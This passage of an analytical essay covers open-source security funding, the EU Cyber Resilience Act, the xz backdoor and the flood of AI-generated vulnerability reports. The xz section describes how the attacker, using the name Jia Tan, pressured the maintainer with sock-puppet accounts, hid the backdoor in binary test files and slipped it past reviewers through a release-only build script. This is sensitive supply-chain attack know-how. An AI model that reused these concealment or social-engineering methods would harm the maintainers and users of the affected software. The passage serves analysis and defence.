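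Fuzzing adds bug reports without adding people to handle them. SyzScope (2022) introduced a tool for judging how dangerous syzbot's findings are and ran it on over a thousand bugs that looked harmless. It found that 183 of them, more than 15%, could give an attacker powerful abilities such as writing to arbitrary memory. Some still had no fix. Syzbot had publicly reported the bugs, but no one had recognized that they were serious.

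Repair depends on whether anyone is responsible for the code. In 2023 the kernel's developers discussed HFS, an old Apple file system that the kernel still supported without a maintainer. Syzbot kept reporting bugs in it, and an attacker could reach those bugs through a desktop that opens USB sticks automatically. No company had a product that relied on HFS, so no company paid anyone to fix the bugs. The share of paid work is high across the kernel as a whole, but it was close to zero for code like HFS.

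Companies pay for some general repair work on the kernel. In February 2021 Google and the Linux Foundation announced that Google would fund two developers, Gustavo Silva and Nathan Chancellor, to work full time on kernel security. Silva would eliminate classes of memory errors, and Chancellor would fix bugs that the Clang compiler exposed. That August, Kees Cook of Google wrote in *Linux Kernel Security Done Right* that the stable versions of the kernel, which receive only fixes, were getting close to 100 fixes a week. He estimated that the kernel and its compilers needed at least 100 more engineers. Cook wanted other companies to hire them, so he had some reason to estimate high, but his figure was 50 times the number Google had funded.

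### What contributors and maintainers say about their time

The kernel is unusual among open-source projects. In 2020 the Linux Foundation and Harvard's Laboratory for Innovation Science surveyed contributors to free and open-source software more broadly and received nearly 1,200 responses. Of those who answered, 48.7% said their employer paid them to contribute, and another 3% said somebody else did. About 44% received no pay.

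Respondents spent an average of 2.27% of their contribution time on security issues, which is less than 14 minutes for someone who contributes ten hours a week. Most had little wish to do more. One called security "a soul-withering chore" and another "an insufferably boring procedural hindrance", much as Viega had described it 20 years earlier. When asked what would help, they wanted free audits, bug and security fixes from other people, and easier ways to add security tools to their automatic tests. About half of the respondents were paid, yet the average was still near 2%. Pay alone doesn't seem to change what people choose to look at, which weakens the many-eyes claim.

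Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers to meet security standards on behalf of its corporate customers, surveyed maintainers specifically, and more than 400 responded in 2024. About 60% described themselves as unpaid hobbyists, the same as the year before, and 60% had quit or considered quitting. They estimated that security took up 11% of their time, up from 4% in Tidelift's 2021 survey. The gap between 11% and 2.27% is partly due to the surveys' different dates, but it also fits the way work flows through a project, since contributors can choose to write features and security reports end up with the maintainers.

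Neither sample is random. The 2020 researchers wrote to people who had worked on widely used projects, which companies are more likely to fund, and also accepted responses from others. People who answer a long questionnaire about open source probably care about it more than average. Tidelift's respondents included people it already knew, and a survey that finds maintainers overworked and underpaid helps Tidelift sell its service. The company also reported that paid maintainers were 55% more likely to follow important security practices. Pay may cause this, but companies may also prefer to pay for projects that were already careful.

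The two surveys' results on pay conflict less than they seem to, because the surveys covered different groups. One covered contributors, many of whom send patches as part of a job, and the other covered maintainers, many of whom started a small project and still run it. Such maintainers are rare in the kernel's statistics but common among the many small libraries.

### Where the companies' money goes

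In 2024 GitHub, the Linux Foundation and the Harvard laboratory published a study of companies' spending on open source. The 501 organizations that responded contributed about $1.7 billion a year. About 86% of this was labour by employees and contractors, and the other 14%, some $240 million, was money paid to projects, foundations and individuals. The median contribution was about $520,000, but the mean works out at $3.4 million, so a few very large contributors account for most of the total.

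The researchers extrapolated from this to $7.7 billion a year for all organizations, but that figure is much weaker because organizations that spend nothing had little reason to answer, and those that did answer often had to guess what their employees' time was worth. The sample is more useful for showing what the money buys. Respondents who described their security efforts mostly mentioned fixing bugs and keeping dependencies up to date. Only 6% gave priority to comprehensive security audits, which Log4j needed in 2013.

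The benefits of open source are much larger than the spending on it. Zorz cites a Harvard Business School estimate that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist. In the same study, about 5% of developers had created over 90% of the value, which suggests that modest funding would have a large effect if it reached the right people.

Much of the paid work goes to the kernel because companies gain enough from their own contributions to justify funding them alone. Intel wants a new processor to work on Linux on the day it goes on sale, and if its own staff don't write the support, nobody will. Getting the code accepted upstream also saves Intel from having to adapt a private copy to every new release. If the work costs $1 million and is worth $10 million to Intel, Intel will pay for it whatever its competitors do. By contrast, a review of a small compression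 library might cost $50,000 and be worth $100,000 to each of a thousand companies. The review is a far better investment, worth $100 million in total, but each company gets its $100,000 benefit if any of the others pays. This is a volunteer's dilemma among companies, and usually each waits for another to pay.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a group member who gains enough from a shared good will provide it alone, even if others use it free. Google runs Linux on its servers and in every Android phone, so fewer kernel bugs are probably worth more to it than syzbot costs. This explains why Google pays for a service that its competitors also use. Such services also depend on the interests of the company that funds them, and they are most likely to appear where a very large company has a large stake. Where no user is large enough to pay alone,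 the alternative is a pooled fund like the Core Infrastructure Initiative.

Companies also support open-source work to earn goodwill and to attract developers, who like working for companies that let them contribute. But neither motive gives a company much reason to choose an unglamorous library over a famous project.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union is using law to change companies' incentives. Its Cyber Resilience Act, in force since 10 December 2024, covers hardware and software products that companies sell in the EU, from routers to accounting programs. Under the Act, whoever puts such a product on the market under its own name is the manufacturer and is responsible for the whole product, including any open-source components it got for free.

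The Act also created a category, the open-source software steward, for organizations such as the Apache Software Foundation. A steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that provides sustained support for particular open-source software meant for commercial use. Stewards have much lighter duties than manufacturers, and individuals who contribute to a project they aren't responsible for have none.

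| | Manufacturer | Open-source steward |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the product | Assess the risks, design for security and check components | Write and follow a cybersecurity policy |
| Fixing flaws | Provide free security updates, normally for at least five years | Encourage effective handling of vulnerabilities |
| Flaws that attackers are using | Warn the authorities within 24 hours and give details within 72 | The same, as far as the steward takes part in development |
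| Fines | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |
| Start of reporting | 11 September 2026 | December 2027 |
| Start of the other duties | 11 December 2027 | 11 December 2027 |

For a while it was unclear when stewards had to begin reporting. In early September 2026, Kroah-Hartman wrote that the EU had updated its FAQ and that "we", presumably projects like the kernel, need to start only in December 2027. He added that many of them had been ready, and welcomed the extra time to make their tools solid.

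Two of the manufacturers' duties under the Act directly affect free-riding. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component must report it to the component's maintainer and, if it has written a fix, share the relevant code. It must also exercise "due diligence" when it builds other people's components into its product. In a 2025 survey by the Linux Foundation's European arm and the OpenSSF, 46% of manufacturers said they relied passively on upstream projects for security fixes. The Act doesn't require anyone to pay maintainers, but it gives manufacturers that use neglected software some of the burden that used to fall only on its maintainers.

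It also covers the last step, installing fixes, where Heartbleed did much of its lasting damage. Manufacturers must provide automatic security updates, on by default, where that makes sense for the product. Such updates might have helped with the printers and firewalls that stayed vulnerable. The rule will take years to show results, because products already on the market by December 2027 are covered only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them.

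Open-source organizations opposed the first version of the law, which the European Commission proposed in 2022. It exempted open-source software only outside "commercial activity", a phrase that could cover a foundation that takes sponsorship or a developer who sells support. In April 2023 the Python Software Foundation warned that it might have to stop offering Python and its package repository in Europe. Other foundations signed an open letter saying that the law would discourage development. Lawmakers responded by adding the steward category and narrowing what counts as commercial. The Eclipse Foundation, a leading critic, welcomed the changes. In April 2024 it joined Apache, the Python foundation, OpenSSL's foundation and three others to draft common security standards for meeting the law.

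Some objections still apply after the rewrite. A volunteer who begins to earn money from a project may legally become its manufacturer, with the full set of duties, and it isn't always clear when this happens. That could discourage the people who, Tidelift found, would like to be paid. Reports from manufacturers will also give maintainers more to handle, although a report that includes a fix takes less work than one without.

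Maintainers also worry that companies will do their due diligence by sending them questionnaires. This has happened before, without a law requiring it. In January 2022, after Log4Shell, a large company emailed Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, and asked him to answer a list of security questions within 24 hours. Curl doesn't use Log4j and isn't written in Java. Stenberg replied that he would gladly answer everything once the company signed a support contract.

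## The xz backdoor: an overworked volunteer as the point of attack

Stenberg could see that the company wanted free work from him, and he refused. In 2022 Lasse Collin, the only maintainer of the compression tool xz, received demands that looked like ordinary impatience from users but were probably part of an attack. Somebody spent over a year becoming his co-maintainer and in February 2024 used that position to put a backdoor into xz. Unlike Heartbleed and Log4Shell, which were mistakes that reviewers had missed, this flaw was deliberate, and the person who planted it had the authority to publish releases.

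### How a compression library got into the login service

Collin and others designed the xz file format between 2005 and 2008. Files compressed with xz are about 70% of the size they would be in the older gzip format, and Linux developers use it to compress source code and kernel images. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used xz. xz includes a library, liblzma, that other programs can load.

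Administrators log in to remote Linux machines through OpenSSH, whose server program is sshd. OpenSSH itself doesn't use liblzma. But Debian, Fedora and several other distributions had patched sshd to notify systemd, which starts and supervises services, when sshd was ready. The patch made sshd load a systemd library, which in turn loaded liblzma, so code from a compression library ran inside the program that controls who can log in. This connection wasn't visible in OpenSSH's own code because the distributions had added it. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS didn't apply the patch, so their versions of sshd never loaded liblzma.

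### Two years of helpful work

The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed the takeover from public records in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). On 29 October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the xz mailing list a first patch, which added a small configuration file for text editors. The patches that followed seem harmless even in retrospect.

On 22 April 2022 an unknown "Jigar Kumar" began to complain that one of Tan's patches was taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four others. In May a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologized, wrote that his resources were "too limited", and mentioned that Tan had been helping him privately and might get a bigger role. On 7 June Kumar wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied the next day that he hadn't lost interest but that his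 "ability to care" had been fairly limited, mostly because of long-term mental health issues. He also reminded the list that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over part of the project. On 29 June Collin wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack* found that some of these accounts used Proton Mail addresses whose encryption keys were created on the day of their first message or a few days earlier. Cox thinks somebody invented the accounts to push Collin into giving Tan more control. This is likely but unproven, and Collin had little reason to suspect it at the time, because plenty of real users are just as rude.

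By the end of 2022, Tan was adding code to the project directly and shared the project's address for bug reports with its maintainer. In March 2023, Tan published a release, and two days later changed the settings of Google's OSS-Fuzz service so that it sent its findings to Tan. In January 2024, Tan moved the project's website to a page Tan controlled.

Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, classified every line Tan changed and found that most were in documentation and translations. Tan also answered users' questions, announced releases and reviewed other people's patches reasonably well, even complicated ones. For most of those two years, Collin was getting the help that underfunded maintainers ask for.

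Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma suggests why this approach works. Most people leave dull upkeep to somebody else, but an attacker will volunteer for it to gain control of the project. The projects that most need help may therefore have the most reason to distrust offers of it. One hostile offer is 1% of the total if 99 honest people also offer, but 20% if the work is so unattractive that only four do.

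### What reviewers could see

On 23 February 2024 Tan added test files to the public repository, two of which contained most of the backdoor in disguised form. A compression library needs malformed and damaged files to check that it handles them properly, and a reviewer can't read them as code. A note that predated Tan explained that many of the test files had been made by hand and that there was no better source for them than the files themselves.

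The files did nothing until a script unpacked them. That script was only in the release archive, the packaged copy of the source that distributions download, which Tan published the next day as version 5.6.0. Release archives often include generated files that aren't in the repository, so one more script looked normal. The script acted only when someone was building a Debian or Red Hat style package for one type of processor, so many developers who compiled xz for themselves would have got a clean library. In the detection formula, p, the chance that a reviewer would find the flaw, was close to zero for those who read only the repository, however many of them there were.

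But concealment isn't the whole explanation, because reviewers also let through suspicious changes in readable code. In late February, a typo in a build test made xz always conclude that Landlock, a Linux security feature that restricts what a program can reach, was unavailable. The records list Collin as the committer, and Cox thinks he probably missed the typo. In 2021, Tan's account had replaced a safe printing function with a less safe one in another project, libarchive. Nobody noticed at the time, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024).

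### Half a second

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who develops the PostgreSQL database, was running Debian's unstable version, where new packages arrive first. Over several weeks he noticed that remote logins were using a lot of processor time and that Valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors, was reporting errors in liblzma. He measured a failed login at 0.81 seconds with the new library and 0.30 seconds without it. He first assumed that somebody had tampered with Debian's package, then traced the problem to the upstream xz project. He announced the backdoor on 29 March 2024 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024).

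The delay arose because the backdoor searched the program's tables of function names in memory whenever sshd started. It then replaced a function that sshd uses to check keys, so anyone with one particular private key could run commands on the machine without logging in.

Other people had come close to finding or disabling the backdoor. Red Hat's distributions began to show the Valgrind errors on 4 March. Tan published a supposed fix, which Cox calls an effective misdirection, but made the real repair by replacing the two test files. Tan said the old files had used random data and the new ones would be easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1 came out the same day, 9 March. On 29 February, a developer had proposed that the systemd library stop loading liblzma, as part of a general effort to reduce its dependencies. Systemd's developers accepted the change on 5 March. Once distributions adopted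 it, the change would have closed the backdoor's route into sshd even if nobody had discovered the backdoor.

By 28 March, when Freund privately reported the backdoor to Debian and a security mailing list for distributors, the backdoored versions had reached Debian's unstable and testing branches, Fedora's development version, the Fedora 40 beta and openSUSE Tumbleweed. Most of these are pre-release systems, but Tumbleweed is a continuously updated distribution that people use every day. Debian went back to the old version of xz within the day. As far as Przymus and Durieux know, nobody used the backdoor.

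Nobody has publicly identified Tan either. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* called it reasonable to suspect a government, given the patience and resources involved. A system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Intercept that nothing yet showed whether a state, a criminal group or one rogue developer was responsible.

### Openness or luck

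LWN reported that some developers saw the discovery as proof that a diligent community can catch a sophisticated attack, while others thought only incredible luck had prevented a disaster. LWN concluded that both could be right, because Freund was lucky to notice the delay but was working in an environment where he could find its cause.

The administrator who spoke to the Intercept went further, saying that Freund could find the backdoor before it shipped only because the project was open. That is partly true. Freund had the source history, so he could show that the script was in the archive but not in the repository, and identify the changes that had added the files. By the time he published, two other developers had isolated the injected code and written a script to check for it. But he traced the backdoor with a debugger and a record of the processor's activity, and both methods also work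 on compiled programs. Someone with his skills might have noticed a problem in a closed program, but would have found it much harder to show where it came from.

Schneier took the other view, that "we got really, really lucky", and believes that similar operations have succeeded before. If defenders catch a share d of such attacks, they miss an average of (1 − d)/d for each one they catch, which is four if d is 20%. This gives some support to Schneier's suspicion, but d can't be estimated from a single known case. LWN speculated, admitting this might be wishful, that better security had made ordinary flaws harder to find and pushed some attackers into a slow and risky plan like this one.

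How lucky the discovery was depends on how many people could have made it. Earlier, the number of users didn't affect the chance of finding a flaw, because users don't read code. Here the flaw caused a half-second delay that users could notice. Suppose one user in 10,000 would trace the delay to its cause. With 10,000 people running the new version, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%, and with 20,000 it is about 86%. So Raymond was right that a large group of testers can expose a problem, in this case a security problem. But the delay was the attacker's mistake, and without it even a much larger group of users would have had nothing to trace.

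The xz case only partly met the four conditions for openness to improve security. Nobody had checked the release archive for security problems, and it was no one's job to compare it with the repository, which would have exposed the extra script. Freund had the necessary skill, although he stressed that he was not a security researcher and that his skill was in measuring performance. The condition about maintainers failed in a way not seen in the earlier cases, because the maintainer publishing the releases was the attacker. Freund deliberately did not file a bug with xz. The distributions acted instead, and could do so quickly because they still had a clean older version.

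Installing updates promptly, the last condition, did harm in this case. Three days before Freund's report, a "Hans Jansen", who had contributed to xz once in 2023, asked Debian to adopt version 5.6.1, and several unknown accounts supported the request. Debian did so on 27 March. Anyone who updated slowly was safer. LWN's *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports growing support for waiting a few days before taking new versions. A few days would not have been enough here, since Freund reported the backdoor 33 days after the first bad release. Waiting also relies on other people to update early and find the problem, which is another form of free-riding, and it leaves known flaws unpatched for longer.

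Still, the backdoor went undetected for only 33 days, compared with 2.2 years for Heartbleed and eight years for Log4Shell. Tan's work seems to have contained little for a reviewer to find for most of the two years that some critics say it went unexamined. The later review confirmed only eight malicious commits.

### Repairing xz and warning others

Collin had to do that review, which covered nearly three years of changes. He started without his GitHub account, which GitHub had suspended along with Tan's and didn't restore until 2 April. GitHub had also blocked access to the xz repository, and LWN thought this hindered the people analysing the attack and protected nobody. According to his page on the incident, Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), Collin published his review notes and clean releases on 29 May 2024.

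As with OpenSSL and Log4j, most of the attention came after the emergency. Przymus and Durieux counted 322 people who took part in the project after the disclosure, only five of whom had been active during the final phase of the attack. One long-standing contributor, who also worked on the Gentoo distribution, became the second main maintainer. In January 2025 Collin opened an account for donations.

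The Open Source Security Foundation at first suggested that part of the problem was that xz lacked the foundation's best-practices badge. LWN thought a badge would do little to prevent the next attack, and noted that the foundation had since removed the remark. On 15 April 2024, the foundation issued a more useful warning with the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects. *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) reported that OpenJS had received a series of similar emails under different names. The senders wanted unspecified "critical vulnerabilities" fixed in a popular project, and asked to become maintainers although they had done little for it. OpenJS refused. It also saw a similar pattern in two projects it did not host, and alerted their leaders and the US government's cybersecurity agency.

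The emails may have come from people as patient as Tan, or from opportunists copying a widely reported story. They were much clumsier than Tan's approach, because Tan had done real work for months before anyone asked for Tan to be promoted. The foundations advised maintainers to watch for endorsements from strangers, unreadable files and false urgency, and to have a second developer review changes, even those from a maintainer. They acknowledged that their technical recommendations would not stop a persistent attacker of this kind.

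### Checking the build

Distributions can check what they build instead of judging who wrote it. Arch Linux switched to building its xz package from the public repository on the day of Freund's private report, and the operating system Haiku made a similar change two days later. Developers also wrote new tools, including backseat-signed, which helps verify that a distribution's package comes from the source the upstream project published.

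Debian made its largest change two years later, in May 2026, when its *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian's software now kept new packages out of the testing branch unless they were reproducible, meaning that an independent rebuild produces an identical file. Maintainers can ask Debian for exceptions. According to Borisov's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*, over 98% of packages already passed.

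This rule protects against someone tampering with Debian's build machines, but on its own it would probably not have stopped the xz backdoor. Tan's script was part of the source that Debian had accepted, so even an untampered rebuild from that source would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, argues that reproducible builds could still have helped. The test is to build the program from both the release archive and the repository, then investigate any difference. This works only if both builds are reproducible. Debian's rule therefore makes the comparison possible, but someone still has to do it.

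*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes that several people review every module and that no module be accepted on one maintainer's approval alone. That would have made Tan's work harder. But Tan was one of xz's two maintainers, so a rule requiring two approvals would have depended entirely on Collin noticing what was in a binary test file. Review by anyone else would have required finding a third person.

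### Can anyone spot the next Jia Tan?

Researchers have also looked for warning signs in the attacker's behaviour. In *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains*, Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues (2025) found that Tan changed an average of 132 lines per file in each commit, compared with Collin's 47, and that the malicious changes came at unusual hours. They also sorted Tan's GitHub messages by writing style and got two groups, which might mean two people shared the account.

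None of these signs is strong. Translations and documentation produce long changes, and Tan did a lot of both. Welsh and colleagues acknowledge that some of Tan's harmless work also came at odd hours. And the two writing styles could come from one person, who might be terse in a bug report and friendly in an announcement.

Nealon (2025), in *Beneath the Mask*, ran a more demanding test. She collected the records of xz and 19 other projects that systemd depends on, and searched for people who had merged their own changes without review soon after joining. Four of the 1,996 people who had proposed changes remained after she excluded long-standing contributors.

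| Person flagged | Project | Time from first contribution to first unreviewed merge | Unreviewed merges | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor A | pcre2 | 2 months | 43 | New lead maintainer, who had met the previous one in person |
| Contributor B | pcre2 | 7 months | 7 | Had contributed for years before the project moved to GitHub |
| Jia Tan | xz | 10 months | 24 | The attacker |
| Contributor C | audit-userspace | 20 months | 3 | Used the same company's email domain as the maintainer |

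Contributor A looks more suspicious than Tan on both measures. A second search, for people who had written a large share of a project's code in a short time, again found Tan and three legitimate developers. Nealon considers both searches useful for deciding whom to examine, which is fair for 20 projects. But she already knew who the attacker was when she chose the criteria, and in a larger search false alarms would far outnumber real attackers. The first search flagged three honest people out of about 2,000, or 0.15%. At that rate, if one contributor in 100,000 were a patient attacker and the search caught every one of them, a search of a million contributors would flag ten attackers and about 1,500 honest people.

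Looking for vulnerable projects instead of dishonest people avoids this problem. *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks* (2025) gave xz the maximum score of 1.0 for how heavily essential Debian packages depend on it, and 0.21 for popularity. The framework's designers, too, already knew about the attack, but a high score for a project is a reason to send help, and acting on it doesn't require accusing anyone.

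At a September 2025 meeting of companies, described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026), participants suggested checking whether a new version can do things the old one couldn't, such as open network connections. They saw a contributor working odd hours or suddenly changing signing keys only as a hint about where reviewers should look.

### What suspicion costs

Nearly all newcomers are honest, and every check on newcomers burdens them too. LWN expected the attack to make maintainers warier even of people they had worked with for years, and considered this partly necessary but also counterproductive, because maintainers need more help. Paying maintainers well doesn't solve the problem, since well-paid maintainers also welcome outsiders. Przymus and Durieux describe the same dilemma, in which a maintainer who examines every offer closely will drive away some good contributors, while one who doesn't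 may let in another attacker like Tan.

The easiest way to check contributors would be to ask who employs them. Contributors A and C were easier to clear because they had used corporate email addresses. But volunteers have no employer to vouch for them, and Nealon points out that people have legitimate reasons to use an alias or to have little presence online. A project that required a verifiable employer would therefore lose mainly volunteers, and it would have turned Tan away only if whoever was behind the account could not arrange a convincing job. Meeting people at conferences, which the two foundations recommend, favours those who can afford to travel.

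Collin also had little personal reason to be strict. Suppose a new helper's work is worth $50,000, one offer in 10,000 leads to a successful attack, and such an attack does $10 billion in damage. The expected damage per offer is then $1 million, twenty times the value of the help. But nearly all of that damage would fall on people downstream, while Collin would be left with the unanswered emails if he refused. On these figures, the companies that rely on xz should have paid someone to vet his helpers or to do the work instead. Nobody knows whether the true rate is closer to one in 10,000 or one in a million. If it is one in a million, the expected damage is $10,000, less than the help is worth, and he was right to accept.

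Posing as a helpful stranger may also be getting easier. Tan's most common contributions, corrections to documentation and translations, are among the easiest to automate, and Tan seems to have used a grammar checker and translation software for them. Przymus and Durieux warn that language models could now make believable contributions much easier to produce. They suggest crediting automated changes to the tool that made them, so that nobody can earn a maintainer's trust with automated work.

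## AI-found bugs and the shortage of people to handle them

Przymus and Durieux worried that attackers would use AI to write convincing patches. For most maintainers, the more immediate problem was AI-written bug reports, mostly from people hoping for a reward or credit. Language models made reports almost effortless to produce, but maintainers still had to triage each one. In 2025 many of the reports described flaws that didn't exist, and from spring 2026 a growing number described real ones.

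### False reports and the end of curl's bounty

Stenberg estimates that curl has about thirty billion installations. From April 2019 the project paid outsiders who reported valid vulnerabilities. During 2025 it began to receive large numbers of reports that were confident and detailed but false, which maintainers call "AI slop". In his conference slides, Stenberg put their share at 30–70% of submissions but noted that the exact rate is hard to assess. The project banned people who sent such reports, shamed some of them in public, and asked reporters to declare their use of AI.

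A bounty makes such reports worth sending even if nearly all fail. Suppose each report costs its sender $2 of effort and one in 100 wins $500. The sender gains an average of $3 per report. If maintainers need an hour to check each report, they spend 100 hours to learn of one flaw.

In January 2026 Stenberg announced that the bounty would end, citing wasted time and a "serious mental toll". He also complained about reporters who tried hard to twist whatever they found into a critical vulnerability. The project began taking reports through GitHub or email, but this worked less well than expected, and a month later it returned to HackerOne, a platform for handling vulnerability reports. The project still does not pay for reports, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

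Other projects had similar trouble. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the OpenSSF, estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, and that some were now getting hundreds at once. Many senders couldn't answer maintainers' follow-up questions. Some had set up an AI agent that searched for bugs and submitted the reports by itself.

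At curl, false reports had almost disappeared by spring, but the project had dropped its reward at about the time the models improved, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. Google's experience suggests that the reward matters, because its reward programme for open-source software still paid for reports and still attracted invalid ones after better models were widely available. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reported that Google stopped taking submissions to the programme on 1 October 2026 after a sharp rise in invalid reports, many of them apparently AI-generated. Google will reassess the programme in early 2027.

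### Better tools, real flaws

In August 2025, while curl was still receiving false reports, Google's Big Sleep team used an AI agent to find a real vulnerability in it. The next month, security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project over 200 potential problems, most of which he had found with an AI code analyser called ZeroPath. Curl's maintainers had run conventional analysers and Google's fuzzer on the code for years and had fixed everything those tools reported, but they still merged about 50 fixes from his first list. His later lists and those of another researcher brought the total to more than 400 fixes.

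Stenberg thinks the new tools found so much because they read source code without having to build the program. People can build curl in countless configurations for different systems, and a conventional analyser examines only the one it is given. In the detection formula, k had been close to zero for some of curl's code, even though curl as a whole was among the most tested programs in the world.

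Robinson told Infosecurity Magazine that in spring 2026 the main problem shifted from the quality of reports to their volume. He linked the shift to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected organizations under Project Glasswing, and to OpenAI's restricted cyber programmes, Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak. However, the reports sent to curl improved slightly earlier. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) dates the improvement to March, and Anthropic did not announce Mythos until April. Researchers rarely told Stenberg which tool they had used, but ordinary access to good models seems to have been enough to improve their reports.

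Through Glasswing, Anthropic offered open-source projects access to Mythos via the Linux Foundation, whose Alpha-Omega project contacted Stenberg. His access never arrived, so somebody else scanned curl and sent him the results on 6 May. The report covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) recounted in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that, after several hours of work, the maintainers agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low in severity. Three of the others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also found about 20 other bugs, with barely any false positives.

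He concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mostly marketing. That is a fair reading of one scan, but curl was a hard test because the easier bugs were gone. Other AI tools had already prompted between 200 and 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. He acknowledged this, and expected any project that had never used such tools to have a huge number of undiscovered flaws.

### The load on curl, OpenSSL and the kernel

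On one Thursday in May 2026, curl received 18 security reports within 24 hours, as many as in two months of 2024, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*. Reports averaged more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. About 15–16% were real vulnerabilities, a return to the level before the false reports. In April, Stenberg had expected the project to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. By November it had confirmed 81.

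Besides triaging and patching each real flaw, somebody has to work out which version introduced it, write an advisory and correspond with the researcher. Stenberg already worked about 50 hours a week on curl, and he wrote that he was now working more than ever, so much that his wife had raised concerns. Companies that buy support contracts pay for his time and that of some colleagues, so he is not strictly a volunteer, but those contracts have not grown with the number of reports. He admitted to being jealous of projects whose horrible bugs had once caused widespread damage, because some of them then got money to hire full-time engineers. OpenSSL is one example.

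OpenSSL is struggling too. It reported in Infosecurity Magazine that its security address received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70. Over twelve months it received a little over 400 vulnerability reports, or about 33 a month, so the highest figures must be recent. Of these, 43 became CVEs, more than the 30 a year it published during the clean-up after Heartbleed. The nine in ten reports that did not become CVEs took about as much expert time as those that did, and sometimes more, because showing that nobody can exploit a flaw is often harder than showing that somebody can.

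In May Torvalds called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws, some of which the developers had already fixed. The detection formula shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each searcher independently finds any given one with probability 30%. Ten searchers will send about 300 reports covering about 97 flaws. Another ten will send about 300 more and add about three flaws. Searchers who use the same model are not independent, so in practice even more of their reports are duplicates.

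The kernel's developers moved AI-found reports to a public channel because researchers can't see on a private list that somebody else has already reported their flaw, according to *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source*, a blog post from May. When Stenberg asked on social media whether other projects saw the same trend, people from 27 projects, including Firefox, Python and Wireshark, said they did. He called the poll unscientific, and maintainers without the problem had little reason to reply.

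Ignoring the reports would be risky, because maintainers cannot tell which ones describe serious flaws without reading them. In autumn, one report described a vulnerability that curl rated "high" severity, its first since 2023. According to Stenberg, the project brought its next release forward to 14 October and planned to fix 21 less severe vulnerabilities in the same version.

### A month without reports

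Curl also tried a pause, which Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*. The project would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August, though companies with paid support contracts would keep their full service. He wrote that the maintainers would read about any emergency in August, or earlier if the person affected bought a contract.

No new company paid. Stenberg (2026) concluded in *What the bliss taught us* that commercial users weren't worried. Free-riding would explain their not paying equally well, and some companies probably don't know that their products contain curl. One month of added disadvantages for companies that didn't pay was not enough to change any of this.

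The maintainers had a good month, reviewing neglected changes, working on code they had put aside, and taking holidays. Several other projects copied the idea. Nobody had to assign an emergency CVE. Stenberg couldn't rule out that attackers had used the time, though he said it would surprise him.

He had also expected a backlog when the project reopened, but it received only seven reports in the first week, one of which described a real vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. A week later the rate was still low, and he had banned the sender of one old-style false report, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 14, 2026*. Other security teams he belonged to had stayed open, and the reports they received had barely slowed, so researchers had probably moved on to other projects instead of saving their findings for curl.

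The lull had ended by October, when Stenberg described the key maintainers as overloaded and close to their limit. Since 26 October, curl has asked researchers to report flaws of low or medium severity openly on GitHub, where anyone can help assess and repair them. Over 90% of submissions in recent years had been below high severity. Stenberg acknowledged that this gives attackers slightly more time to use the flaws and that a report takes as much work in public as in private, but he hoped more people would share the work. Open reporting is close to what Raymond recommended, but curl adopted it because its maintainers had run out of time.

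### How 9,791 findings became 99 reports

In November GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, published the results of an experiment in which they did the triage before contacting maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026) described it on GitHub's blog in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. The experiment covered AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty.

The Hacker News' *Microsoft's MDASH AI System Finds 16 Windows Flaws Fixed in Patch Tuesday* (2026) described the stages of the scanner, codenamed MDASH. Auditor agents flag suspicious code, and debater agents try to refute the findings. The system then groups findings that describe the same flaw and tries to prove that the flaw is real. People still had a good deal of work to do in the pilot.

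| Stage | Number | Share of the stage before | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 9,791 | | Microsoft's AI scanner |
| Private reports with a proposed fix | 99 | 1.0% | Automatic triage, GitHub's Security Lab and seven Microsoft researchers |
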